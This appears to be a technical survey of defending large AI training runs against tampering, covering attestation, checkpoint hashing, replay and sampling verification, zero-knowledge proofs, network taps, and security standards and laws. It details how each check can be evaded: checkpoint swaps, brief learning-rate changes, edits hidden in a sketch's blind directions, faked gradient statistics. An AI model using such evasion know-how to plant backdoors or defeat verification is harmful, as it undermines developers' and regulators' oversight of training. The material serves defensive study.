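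Neither research system has run near the scale of a large training cluster. The Atlas tests involved fine-tuning a small language model and a document-ranking model, and Spoczynski and colleagues leave distributed training to future work.

Atlas cut verification time by up to half by storing the results of earlier checks instead of repeating them. But in their later paper, Spoczynski and Melara warn that a stored result is no longer valid if someone changes the weights after the check. A job that resumes from a checkpoint should therefore always hash it again.

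AIBoMGen took about 0.4 seconds to produce its record, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. But hashing time grows with model size, so a 14 TB checkpoint would take longer. The platform supports only a few types of job in TensorFlow, Google's training framework, so researchers who write new training code could not use it.

Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who breaks out of the training container or steals the signing key could defeat AIBoMGen. They recommend keeping the key in an HSM and changing it regularly. AIBoMGen also doesn't yet link one job's record to the next, so it can't show which checkpoint in a series is the newest.

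The two systems also defend against different attackers. AIBoMGen is meant to stop a model's maker from lying about how they trained it, and it relies on a neutral organisation to run the platform. If a developer's own administrators ran it, AIBoMGen would give the developer little protection against them. Atlas protects against a dishonest cloud provider but depends on the log's operator being honest. Outside witnesses would reduce that dependence.

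### Linking a checkpoint to an attestation report

A verifier needs a link between a checkpoint's signed manifest and the attestation report from the server that produced it. A valid signature on the manifest doesn't show which software produced the checkpoint, and a normal attestation report shows what a server was running but doesn't identify any checkpoint. Without that link, an attacker could present a genuine report from one server next to a checkpoint from another.

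Reports from confidential VMs have a small field that the software inside can fill. One method is to put the hash of the manifest there:

*report* = Sign(hardware key, software measurements, H(*manifest*, nonce))

The verifier checks the hardware's signature, compares the measurements with the reference values, and recomputes the hash from the manifest. Each checkpoint needs new reports because every server must attest to the hash of its own shard. With 2,000 servers and a checkpoint every 2,000 seconds, that is about 86,000 reports a day.

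The other method needs fewer reports. The software creates a key pair inside the trusted execution environment, puts the hash of the public key in one report, and signs every later manifest with the private key:

- *report* = Sign(hardware key, software measurements, H(public key))
- *signature* = Sign(private key, H(*manifest*))

Atlas signs its records with this kind of key. But a report made on the first day of a run doesn't cover what happens to the server afterwards, so the software should create a new key and report at regular intervals.

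A TPM allows a third method, which Aguirre and Millet (2024) describe in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*. Their system, AICert, extends the TPM's registers, which already contain the start-up measurements, with hashes of the training inputs and final weights. A signed copy of the registers then binds the inputs and weights to the software that ran.

AICert is a proof of concept for fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no outside party had audited it when it was described. It uses a virtual TPM supplied by the cloud provider's systems, so a verifier has to trust the provider.

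A TPM records whatever hash the software sends it, so its record proves a model's provenance only if that software is sound. Aguirre and Millet's description of the result as "irrefutable proof of model provenance" is therefore too strong. All three methods also fail if an attacker can forge attestation reports, which the memory attacks on Intel's and AMD's processors made possible.

### Changes made before the hash

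A hash protects a checkpoint only against changes made after hashing. Suppose the run saves a clean checkpoint at step 50,000, and an attacker edits the weights in a server's memory at step 50,040. At step 50,100 the server hashes the edited weights, and the signing service signs the manifest. The signature is valid, the log is consistent and the attestation report lists approved software. Later checks compare the file with the hash of the edited weights, so they would reject the correct weights if an engineer restored them.

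Sentry assumes that the person or machine signing a model is honest. Tan and colleagues note that integrity checks alone can't rule out a backdoor.

Some of the exposure to tampering occurs during the save. If a training program copies the checkpoint to main memory and writes it to storage in the background, the copy may stay in memory unhashed for some time. Hashing the checkpoint on the GPU before copying it would shorten this period.

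A run with several replicas can do better by comparing hashes of the replicas' weights. In Meta's design, the weights should stay identical across replicas if the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. If each replica hashed its weights at the same step, a direct edit to one of them would cause a mismatch. A replica that rejoined the run could check the weights it copied from another in the same way. This comparison would miss a false gradient or altered training code, because both would change every replica equally.

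If a training run saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, nobody hashes the 99 sets of weights in between. An attacker could raise the learning rate for 90 of the steps between two checkpoints and then restore it, and both checkpoints' manifests would list the approved setting.

Saving more often helps an investigator find out when a change happened, but it doesn't remove this exposure, because the weights are in memory throughout the run. To look for weights that moved too far in one interval, the investigator needs earlier checkpoints that the attacker has not altered since they were saved. The signed log provides these. The links between manifests then show which later checkpoints descend from the suspect one.

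Only re-running the recorded steps can test whether they led from one checkpoint to the next, and each test takes less compute when checkpoints are closer together. At Meta's checkpoint rate, repeating one interval on the same number of machines would take about half an hour, compared with more than two hours for Solar Open.

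## Can anyone check that one checkpoint led to the next?

Signed hashes can show that two checkpoints are the ones a run saved, but they can't show that training turned one into the other. The most direct test is re-execution, which means repeating the recorded steps and comparing the results. Suppose a developer wants to check steps 50,000 to 50,100:

1. A separate group of machines loads the checkpoint from step 50,000 and checks its hash against the signed log.
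2. It loads the approved code, libraries and settings.
3. It runs 100 training steps on the recorded batches, in the same order and with the same random seeds.
4. It hashes the resulting weights and optimizer state and compares them with the manifest for step 50,100.

If the hashes match, the approved code and the recorded data lead from one checkpoint to the other. This test would expose an edit to the weights in memory, or a learning rate that an attacker raised for 90 steps and then restored.

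*OVIG* applies the same idea to a whole run. A run of *N* steps with a saved state every *s* steps has *N*/*s* intervals, rounded up. Each interval has to start from the state where the previous one ended, so an attacker can't change the model between intervals. The first interval has to start at the declared starting checkpoint, and the last has to end at the finished model.

A mismatch is useful evidence only if an honest replay would have matched. With ordinary training software, it often wouldn't.

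### Why an honest replay can give different results

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. In the common 32-bit format, whole numbers just above 16,777,216 are exact only if they are even, which gives:

- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216
- 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

In the top line, rounding removes each 1 as soon as the computer adds it. In the bottom line, the two 1s combine before rounding can remove them.

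A GPU calculates each entry of a large matrix by adding thousands of products, and splits the work among many threads. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) explains that the order of some additions depends on when each thread runs, so it can change between two runs on the same chip. The paper found this in matrix multiplication, in attention (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones) and in the exchange of gradients between GPUs.

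Other differences come from the set-up. A library may choose a different kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU) for a different chip or matrix size. Changing the number of machines changes how the gradients are grouped. In Meta's design, where replicas can drop out and rejoin, the record would need to show which replicas contributed to each step.

The differences start in the last digits but can grow, because each step builds on the one before. A hash comparison fails if even one bit differs.

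One response is to accept results that are close enough. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, replay short segments of a run and measure the error as a fraction of the distance the weights moved:

*error = |replayed end − recorded end| / |replayed end − start|*

The tolerance, a fraction of the distance the weights moved, was set by replaying segments of the verifier's own honest training. For an image-recognition network whose GPU calculations did not repeat exactly, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, the check would accept a recorded result that was wrong by most of that distance. Even at 0.05, a careful edit to a few neurons might pass.

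### What exact repetition costs

Developers don't need a tolerance if they fix the order of every addition. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues did this for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs. They chose repeatable kernels, fixed the algorithm for matrix multiplication and used a communication method that always adds gradients in the same order.

| Length of training passage | Normal step | Repeatable step | Slowdown |
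|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the delay came from calculating gradients for attention, which takes up more of each step as passages get longer. The later phases of the Solar Open run used passages of 32,000 and 100,000 tokens, so exact repetition might have slowed them by more than 8%. Better scheduling could reduce the delay. A method called DASH, published in 2026, makes repeatable attention about 1.28 times as fast.

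The test did not include tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share the work of a single layer. Large runs often use it, and the GPUs must then add up their partial results at every layer. The fast method for doing this inside a server did not give exactly repeatable results for messages above 128 MB, and the repeatable settings lost 64% or 89% of the bandwidth. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the better setting could lengthen each step by 6% to 10%. They think overlapping communication with calculation might hide much of the delay, but they haven't measured this. As a remedy, they propose a custom program for the fixed layout of eight GPUs in a server.

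A fixed order is not enough if the replay uses another type of GPU, because chips differ in how they add and round. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed that the trainer calculate at a higher precision than the model needs, round the intermediate results, and record the direction of rounding for values close to a boundary. An auditor with a different GPU then rounds those values in the same direction. This gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU, but the largest model tested had only 117 million weights.

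Another option is to emulate the original chip in software. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes recording the GPU model, the software versions, the batch size and the division of work among GPUs, so that other hardware could repeat the additions in the original order. Cankaya has demonstrated this for inference with a model of 4 billion weights, using an emulator that was not built for speed.

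For a developer with spare GPUs of the same type, replaying on those is simpler.

### How many steps to replay

Replaying every step would double the computing cost of a run, so most proposals replay a random sample. If a verifier replays each step with probability *p*, and *k* steps are false, the chance of catching at least one is:

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

This assumes that replaying a false step always exposes it.

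| False steps | Chance of detection, replaying 1% of steps | Chance of detection, replaying 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
| 90 | 60% | 99.99% |
| 300 | 95% | Almost 100% |

Replaying a random sample of steps works well against altered training code, because the code makes every step false until someone removes it. Replaying 1% of steps would catch at least one of 300 false steps about 95% of the time, and at 20 seconds a step, 300 steps take 100 minutes. Sampling is much weaker against a checkpoint swap, which happens only once. Replaying 1% of steps would catch a single swap 1% of the time, and catching it 95% of the time would require replaying 95% of the run.

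The chance of catching the attack also depends on the size of the sampled unit. The 90 steps with a raised learning rate all fall between two checkpoints. If the developer can replay only whole intervals, replaying 1% of them catches the attack 1% of the time. Replaying 1% of individual steps takes about the same amount of computation and catches it 60% of the time. But this requires the exact state before each sampled step, and a run that saves a checkpoint every 100 steps doesn't keep all of those states.

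The attacker also mustn't know in advance which steps the verifier will check, so the cluster should record its results before the verifier draws the sample. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the verifier has a fixed total of ten checks and reveals them as the run proceeds, an attacker who has seen the tenth can falsify everything that follows. The verifier can avoid this by choosing each segment independently, with the same small probability.

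Two additional rules help detect a single swap. One, the continuity rule, requires each step to start from exactly the state where the previous step ended. The cluster hashes the state after each step and again before the next, so a swap between steps always causes a mismatch, however few steps the developer replays. To avoid the mismatch, an attacker has to disguise the swap as the result of a training step.

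That disguise is difficult if the developer always replays the largest updates, because replacing the weights with those of another model usually moves them much further than a normal step does. An attacker can spread the movement over many steps, but each of those steps is false, and random replay may catch one. Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so an attacker would need about 100 false steps to move a weight by 100 times the learning rate without standing out. Replaying a random 1% of steps would catch at least one of them 63% of the time.

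"Largest" should cover both the largest overall change and the largest change to any single weight. Otherwise an edit to seven neurons could go unnoticed among billions of ordinary changes. An edit no larger than the change from one normal training step would still usually escape detection, though it is unclear whether one that small could plant a working backdoor.

### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

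The rule about the largest updates comes from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The trainer keeps a log of checkpoints and of the data used between them, and a verifier replays selected parts. It was originally meant to let someone prove that they had trained a model rather than stolen it.

Later researchers constructed false logs that passed the check and took less computation to produce than honest training. They exploited the tolerance for rounding differences and the trainer's freedom to choose the data. A cheat could invent a path between two sets of weights, then find data that appeared to produce each small step along it.

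In 2023 Shavit extended the idea to rules on large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they held in memory, and inspectors would check that declared training runs accounted for the snapshots. The same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which includes a test that needs no replay. A language model briefly does better on examples it has just seen, so a verifier can check whether each checkpoint fits the claimed order of the data. Liu and Sharma object that a model can pass this test on all the declared data and still have trained on something extra. In their experiments, the test did not reliably detect added data.

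### Training Witnesses

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma described a system that records every training step and replays a random sample during the run. A separate program, the prover, runs beside the training job and does the following at each step:

1. It records a hash of the batch, a short summary of the weights called a sketch, and a hash of the optimizer state.
2. The training job runs the step, and the prover records the new sketch and the new state hash.
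3. The prover calculates a random number from these records and a nonce that its signing component generates. The number decides whether to replay the step.
4. For a replay, the prover restores the earlier weights and state and runs the declared training program again. It compares the sketch, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once, and links the record to the previous one.

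The training job must commit to its result before the prover decides whether to replay the step, so a cheat can't falsify only the steps that won't be replayed. Each signing key comes from the previous one through a one-way function, so an intruder who steals today's key can't re-sign yesterday's records.

The replay runs on the same GPUs while most of the necessary data is still in memory, which solves the problem of keeping the state before every sampled step. It also means that the outside verifier only has to read the records as they arrive, so it needs no GPUs, and one processor core was enough in the tests.

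The sketch makes it practical to check the weights at every step. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix *Q* with far fewer columns, then hashes the result:

*sketch = H(weights × Q)*

If a row has 4,096 weights and *Q* has 41 columns, the multiplication reduces the row to 41 numbers. A change *δ* to the row leaves those numbers unchanged only if *δ* × *Q* = 0. Liu and Sharma prove that any such change must alter at least 42 weights in the row, so an attacker's edit to just a few weights will show up in the sketch.

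An edit that changes more weights might go undetected. The 41 numbers leave 4,055 independent directions in which the row can change without affecting the sketch, and the attacker can find them because *Q* is public. If the optimizer state is correct, a replay can then catch the change only through the one randomly chosen weight. In a model with 2 billion weights, it would catch a change to 42 of them about once in 48 million replays. The proven guarantee against this kind of attacker is therefore much weaker than the sampling formula suggests.

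Liu and Sharma tested how easily someone could exploit this. They retrained a model with 100 million weights to change its predictions on chosen passages while trying to keep its sketch the same. In some tests, they allowed changes only in the hidden directions. The sketch still exposed every altered model they reported, at the precision of the check. This is good evidence that a straightforward attack would fail, but a more determined attacker might succeed.

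The main tests altered the training data by replacing, adding or removing sequences. With 1% of steps replayed, the system almost always caught these attacks at the levels earlier research had found harmful. The attacks were spread evenly over the run, so they produced many false steps that a replay could catch. Swapped weights disguised as the result of a single step would still escape 99% of the time, because the steps to replay are chosen at random, regardless of how far the weights moved. Always replaying the largest updates as well would be a natural addition.

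Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with between 100 million and 2.02 billion weights. It slowed training of the largest model, on two H100 GPUs, by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. A 19% slowdown on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be equivalent to losing about 16,000 of them, but nobody knows whether the slowdown would be the same at that size. In a short test on the same hardware, the training loss was identical with and without the system.

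These results depend on several assumptions:

- The trainer can't alter or imitate the part of the prover that signs the records. Liu and Sharma's proofs assume a cryptographically secure way of guaranteeing this, but the fast version relies on disguised code that is hard to take apart.
- The starting weights contain nothing harmful. The system checks what happens after the start.
- Nobody restarts the run until the random choices happen to miss the false steps. Each nonce allows one attempt, and an abandoned run counts as a failure.

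The disguised code is the weakest of these if the cluster is compromised, because the prover runs on machines the attacker may control. Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to forge a record, and it failed. But they had no full professional security audit, and a capable intruder could spend months trying. Running the signing program inside a trusted execution environment would protect it better, at least against attackers without physical access.

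### What SciCheck adds

Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck for scientists who want to check each other's training runs. It replays ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps and examines gradient statistics. The tests used three small networks with between 100,000 and 500,000 weights.

The replay results roughly followed the sampling formula. When 10% of a run was invented, the formula predicted that at most 35% of such runs would pass, and between 31% and 49% did. When half the run was invented, none passed. But replay would catch a single altered segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time, depending on the run's length. SciCheck also doesn't yet enforce continuity, so a cheat could submit segments from one run and the final model from another. Nguyen and colleagues say that comparing the hashes at the ends of segments would fix this.

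The statistical check takes less computation per submission and covers every step. Its most useful measure compares the average gradient with the typical size of the gradients. Reversing the sign of a fraction *s* of the gradient entries multiplies this measure by about (1 − 2*s*)², so reversing 10% of them leaves about 64% of its normal value, and reversing half leaves almost nothing. The check caught every run with 30% or 50% of the signs reversed. With 10% reversed, it caught no runs in two of the networks and 29% of runs in the third.

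These statistics help only if they are genuine. A run that copied its statistics from honest training looked normal to every detector the researchers tried. The ByteDance colleagues similarly allege that normal-looking readings hid oversized gradients. A developer would need to collect the statistics through software the attacker can't alter, or recalculate them during a replay.

Checking one run with the complete SciCheck system takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as repeating the run, because the verifier first trains a reference model. The replays themselves took less than 1.5 seconds for each submission.

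### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. A company could use one to prove to a regulator that its training followed declared rules, without handing over the weights or the data. Whoever checks the proof doesn't need to trust the machine that produced it, because no one can feasibly produce a valid proof of a false result.

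The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs need. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much work as the training itself. VeriLoRA, a recent system, takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a limited kind of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights. Such systems also use exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the rounded one that the GPU performed.

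Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only random samples of the computation, using rules that reproduce the GPU's rounding. During training, the GPUs would publish Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate results in every layer. An auditor would later choose a step and some entries from those results. The developer would repeat the step, then prove that the chosen entries were correct and matched the published roots.

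With 4,605 random entries, the auditor would have at most about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of missing an error that affected at least 1% of a set of results. But if the error affected only one entry in a million, the same sample would catch it less than 0.5% of the time. Sampling inside a step therefore has the same weakness as sampling steps, and could miss an edit to a few neurons.

They estimate that proving one full step of a model with 405 billion weights would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. For a run of 100,000 steps, they propose only ten such proofs, along with thousands of cheaper checks on parts of steps. Together, the proofs and checks would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. The run itself would be 2% to 10% slower or more expensive, mostly because training would have to be exactly reproducible.

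None of this exists yet as a working system. The design doesn't cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres or mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network. Its developers list 13 unsolved problems and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. The riskiest problem is proving the gradient calculation for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic, which they say nobody has done.

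### Network taps and separate machines

All the records described so far come from the cluster itself. A network tap provides an independent record by copying the data that passes through a cable. The simplest kind is an optical splitter, which sends part of the light in a fibre to a second fibre and runs no software that an attacker could take over.

In Cankaya's design, a device behind the splitter hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the original traffic or the means to reproduce it. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random, and the operator supplies the matching data to a small group of machines with no outside connection. Those machines check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and compare the results.

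Cankaya designed this for rival governments, so the isolated group contains separate machines trusted by each side and by a third party. The machines release a result only if they agree. Fast AI chips are too complex for either side to trust fully, so a simple, trusted device gives the chips the inputs but withholds the claimed answer, which a compromised chip could otherwise repeat to pass the test.

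Training is harder to tap than inference. For inference, the verifier can tap the fairly light traffic that enters and leaves a group of a few hundred GPUs. Training spreads one calculation over the whole cluster, so the taps have to either cover the gradients moving between servers or surround the entire cluster. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, which no longer has dedicated circuits for the SHA-256 hash, can hash about 10 GB a second, about a fifth of what one 400-gigabit network card can carry. Using a DPU as the tap would also bring back the risks that Eclypsium demonstrated.

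Network taps can't see the traffic between GPUs in the same server. The verifier also has to work out which bytes belong to which gradient, and this depends on settings in NVIDIA's communication software that can change between versions. But each training step involves a known number of exchanges between servers, so the verifier could count them without decoding anything and find steps missing from the cluster's own log.

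In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues discuss taps and partial re-execution as ways for governments to check each other's large AI projects. They consider both methods promising but expect that a determined state could get around them until much more research is done.

### When the developer is honest but the cluster is compromised

Most of this work assumes that the developer is the one cheating. A developer checking its own run for tampering has an easier problem in several ways.

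A developer checking its own training run can copy the checkpoints, data and code to its own replay machines. It doesn't have to hide them from the checker, so it doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs or a neutral room with equipment from rival states. It can also keep spare GPUs of the same type and set up the run to repeat exactly.

The developer also sets the starting weights, the code and the order of the data before training begins. The attacks on proof-of-learning relied on the fact that the trainer could choose data to fit a false log. An intruder in the cluster can't do this if the replay machines read the data from the developer's protected copy. Altered batches would then produce a mismatch when the developer replayed those steps.

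A mismatch also has milder consequences for a developer than for governments. Cankaya notes that between governments, a technical fault that looks like cheating could destroy an agreement, and a government that did cheat could dismiss the evidence as a fault. A developer can repeat the interval on a third group of machines and, if necessary, return to an earlier checkpoint.

False alarms could be common, however. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that silent data corruption occurs roughly once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, 100 steps of 20 seconds take about 55,000 GPU-hours, so an interval of that length might contain between 0.5 and 5.5 events on average. One event can be enough to change the final hash. The rate may be much lower in practice, since such errors rarely interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3, but many errors don't interrupt a run. A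 record of every step, like the one Liu and Sharma propose, would help engineers find where the replay first differs from the original and then test the servers involved.

Replaying a sample of the training run seems manageable. In a design like Meta's, with 10 to 20 replicas, a separate group the size of one replica could calculate every replica's share of a batch in turn and add the gradients in the recorded order. Replaying 100 steps would take this group about 6 to 11 hours, compared with half an hour for the full cluster. It could therefore check about one interval in every 10 to 20. This would require 5% to 10% more hardware, in addition to the overhead of making the run repeat exactly. The developer could choose most of the intervals at random and the rest from those with the largest updates.

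Deterrence is less useful to an honest developer. Cankaya's design relies on a government deciding that the risk of exposure outweighs the benefit of cheating. An intruder nobody can identify may have little to lose, and the developer needs to know whether this particular model has been altered. A 63% chance of catching an attack may be enough to deter a government, but if an attack does happen, the developer still has a 37% chance of deploying the altered model.

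The replay machines must also be out of the attacker's reach. If they load the same altered library as the main cluster, they will repeat the same wrong calculation and the hashes will match. The developer should build the replay machines' software from reviewed source code, separately from the main cluster's software, manage the machines through a different network and give control of them to different people. Even then, replay can't detect a backdoor that an insider has slipped into the approved code or the protected copy of the data, because both groups of machines will train it into the model.

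## What do security standards ask, and what do AI developers do?

A developer can attest its servers, sign its checkpoints and replay some of its training steps, but each measure takes money or time. Standards and laws can push developers to adopt these measures anyway. Many of those standards and laws grew out of concern about attackers copying the weights rather than tampering with training.

### Security levels written for theft

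*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research institute RAND, defines the five levels (SL1 to SL5) usually used to assess AI developers' security. Each level describes the strongest attack a company's protection should withstand.

| Level | Attack it should withstand | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by a professional | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
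| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The ranking of attackers works for tampering too, since the same break-in can be used for theft or tampering. The defences against theft work less well against tampering. For example, the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues caps the amount of data that can leave the zone where the weights are. At a cap of one megabyte a second, copying out a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take 23 days. A backdoor needs far less data. GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small language model changed 119,300 weights, or about 240 kilobytes of new values at the same precision. An attacker would also send those values into the zone, and the cap covers only data leaving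 it.

### Four documents from 2026

Four documents published in 2026 go further towards integrity. None of them binds a private AI developer by itself.

The SL5 standard is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists. It contains 43 controls, written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The standard is meant to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and switch on that protection within six months of deciding to. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, so controls missing from it may be added later.

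NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, analyses threats and suggests solutions but doesn't set detailed requirements. It builds on SP 800-234, an overlay that adapts NIST's general controls to scientific supercomputers. Private organisations can use it voluntarily. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centres lack "established standards, guidelines, and best practices" for security.

The third document, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), is a finished specification from a European standards body. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a platform can conform without following every recommendation. Companies can adopt it voluntarily, and a customer could require it by contract.

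RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities for running trained models. It proposes strict separation between systems, one-way data links, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. RAND says operators could build such a facility with proven technology. The design relies on software and weights that stay fixed, so a training cluster couldn't adopt it unchanged.

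The table compares the three documents that cover training.

| | SL5 draft | NIST draft | ETSI specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up integrity | Required for accelerators | Recommended | Secure boot required |
| Checkpoints | No specific control | Discussed as protection against faults | Integrity checks on stored AI assets recommended |
| Logs | Tamper-evident record of attestation required | Extensive logging recommended | Logging required, protection from changes recommended |
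| Training recovery | No specific control | Recommended for faults | Required, including after attacks |

### Start-up and signed code

The SL5 draft has the strictest rules for accelerators, which must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, store their boot measurements for attestation, and check a signature on all other code before running it. That code includes the small programs that perform individual calculations. GPUBreach showed that an attacker could alter these programs in a GPU's memory, and a signature check before a program starts would not catch a change made afterwards.

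Accelerators must also authenticate each other before they exchange data, without relying on the server. Buyers must test a sample of the chips before accepting delivery, for example by checking that the chips reject unsigned code. NVIDIA's current GPUs don't meet some of these requirements because they depend on the CPU for part of their isolation.

ETSI requires a platform to "support and implement a secure boot mechanism". It mentions measurement and remote attestation only in an example of how to do this. A server that checks signatures at start-up but never reports which version it loaded could therefore meet the requirement, even if that version is outdated. ETSI is stricter about access. It prohibits remote access to accounts with root privileges and requires manufacturers to disable physical debugging ports.

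Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centres. They recommend a hardware root of trust and confidential computing, but don't specify what each server should measure or how often another machine should check it. MITRE's draft framework is much closer to something an engineer could implement, with a default check every 60 seconds.

### Recovery after an attack

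ETSI has the most extensive requirements for training recovery. It requires a platform that trains models to detect problems in chips, servers and the network, whether a fault or a cyberattack caused them. The platform must then restore the training procedure, its intermediate data and its settings to their state when the problem occurred, and resume training once it is working again.

Following that rule after an attack could restore the attacker's changes, although the rule is sensible for a broken server. If an intruder edits the weights on Monday and monitoring detects the intrusion on Wednesday, the state saved on Wednesday contains two days of training on altered weights. The developer needs the last checkpoint from before the edit, and needs a trustworthy record to find it. ETSI recommends checking the integrity of AI assets before use but doesn't require it, so a platform could meet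 the recovery rule without checking the hash of the checkpoint it loads.

Guo and Tomlinson treat checkpoints mainly as a way to survive hardware failures. They say that recovery should not compromise the integrity of the work, but they don't explain how to check this. They also describe a faster method, in which the surviving machines repeat only the part of a training step that a failed machine lost. This avoids reloading a checkpoint, but the run then continues from whatever those machines hold in memory, with no saved file to compare with a signed hash.

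The SL5 draft has no control specifically for checkpoints or recovery, but one of its general rules could help. The rule requires two people to authorise sensitive operations, and at least one of them must hold the highest of the draft's five staff clearance levels. Each company defines which operations are sensitive, with emphasis on those involving its most capable models. A company could apply this rule to loading any checkpoint other than the run's own latest one.

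### Logs that someone else can check

All three documents call for records of what happened. ETSI says "Log data should be protected such that it cannot be modified after being recorded". It recommends cryptographic checks on the logs and an alert when a check fails, and an annex suggests Merkle trees for this. ETSI also recommends a "model bill of materials", a protected record of how a model was trained, which investigators could use later.

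Guo and Tomlinson want automated, real-time logging because occasional audits can miss changes to a constantly updated system. Their ideal record would trace data from its arrival in the data centre to its influence on the weights, but they give no practical method for tracing that influence. Banerjee and Aarne expect even storing full snapshots of every training step would probably create major storage bottlenecks.

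The SL5 draft calls for "continuous attestation verification with tamper-evident logging". This would help an investigator find out which server ran unapproved software, but it wouldn't record whether each change to the weights was correct.

None of these requirements provides the independent witnesses that would stop a company's own administrators from keeping two versions of a log. ETSI comes closest by recommending that platforms be able to send logs to a trusted third party, although the reason it gives is limited local storage.

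### NIST's next steps

The comment period on the NIST data-centre draft closed on 25 September 2026. In November, NIST published work on two related subjects. On 9 November, it released a draft that classifies attacks on AI systems and their countermeasures (NIST, 2026). Comments on that draft are open until 18 December. It supplies common terms for later standards and does not revise the data-centre draft.

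NIST also plans guidance on responding to incidents that involve training data, models and the infrastructure that supports them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It may expand its advice on logging to cover a model's origins and the evidence that investigators need. That could fill part of the gap in the recovery rules, because operators would know what to preserve before replacing a server and restarting the job.

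More detailed standards may follow. NIST held a workshop on AI data centres in July 2026 whose agenda included a RAND standard for SL3, a framework from NIST's AI centre, and a RAND talk called "Integrity First: Receipts Not Vibes".

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers tampering as well as theft. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or outside the company. But the law lets developers choose their own measures, and a company could satisfy this clause with a general description of its access controls.

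The same law requires developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, but unauthorised modification of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A company that found a swapped checkpoint before releasing the model would not have to report it under that clause, so other developers might never hear of the attack.

The EU's AI Act makes adequate cybersecurity a legal requirement for the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks and for the infrastructure they run on. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code's main security commitment concerns unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Tampering usually involves unauthorised access, and the code's measures against insiders also mention sabotage by AI models. But a rule about unauthorised access is a poor fit for an insider who alters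 a training run using access the company has approved.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an earlier report from Banerjee's institute, IAPS, recommends that the United States include AI data centres in its planned rule on cyber incident reporting. The law behind that rule covers incidents that cause a substantial loss of integrity, so it could apply to some tampering that has not yet injured anyone.

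### What developers have published

Security staff from large AI companies contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but note that this does not imply endorsement. Contributing did not commit any of those companies to the standard.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to protective measures. The company recommended stronger security as models reached certain capabilities. Its stated purpose was to reduce the risk of someone stealing the weights.

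When Anthropic moved to a higher security standard in May 2025, it reported that it already required two people to approve access to weights, managed changes more strictly, and limited staff computers to a list of approved programs. The company presented these measures as protection against theft, but the first two can also stop one person from altering a model alone. How much they protect a training run depends on whether they cover write access to checkpoints and edits made directly on a running machine, like those alleged at ByteDance.

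OpenAI reported in June 2024 that more than one person had to approve code before it entered the branch from which the company deployed changes to its research infrastructure. Automated checks also enforced the expected configuration on each change. This is the clearest of these published measures against alteration, but it covers the systems that run the research. The description does not establish that a second person reviewed every researcher's training code.

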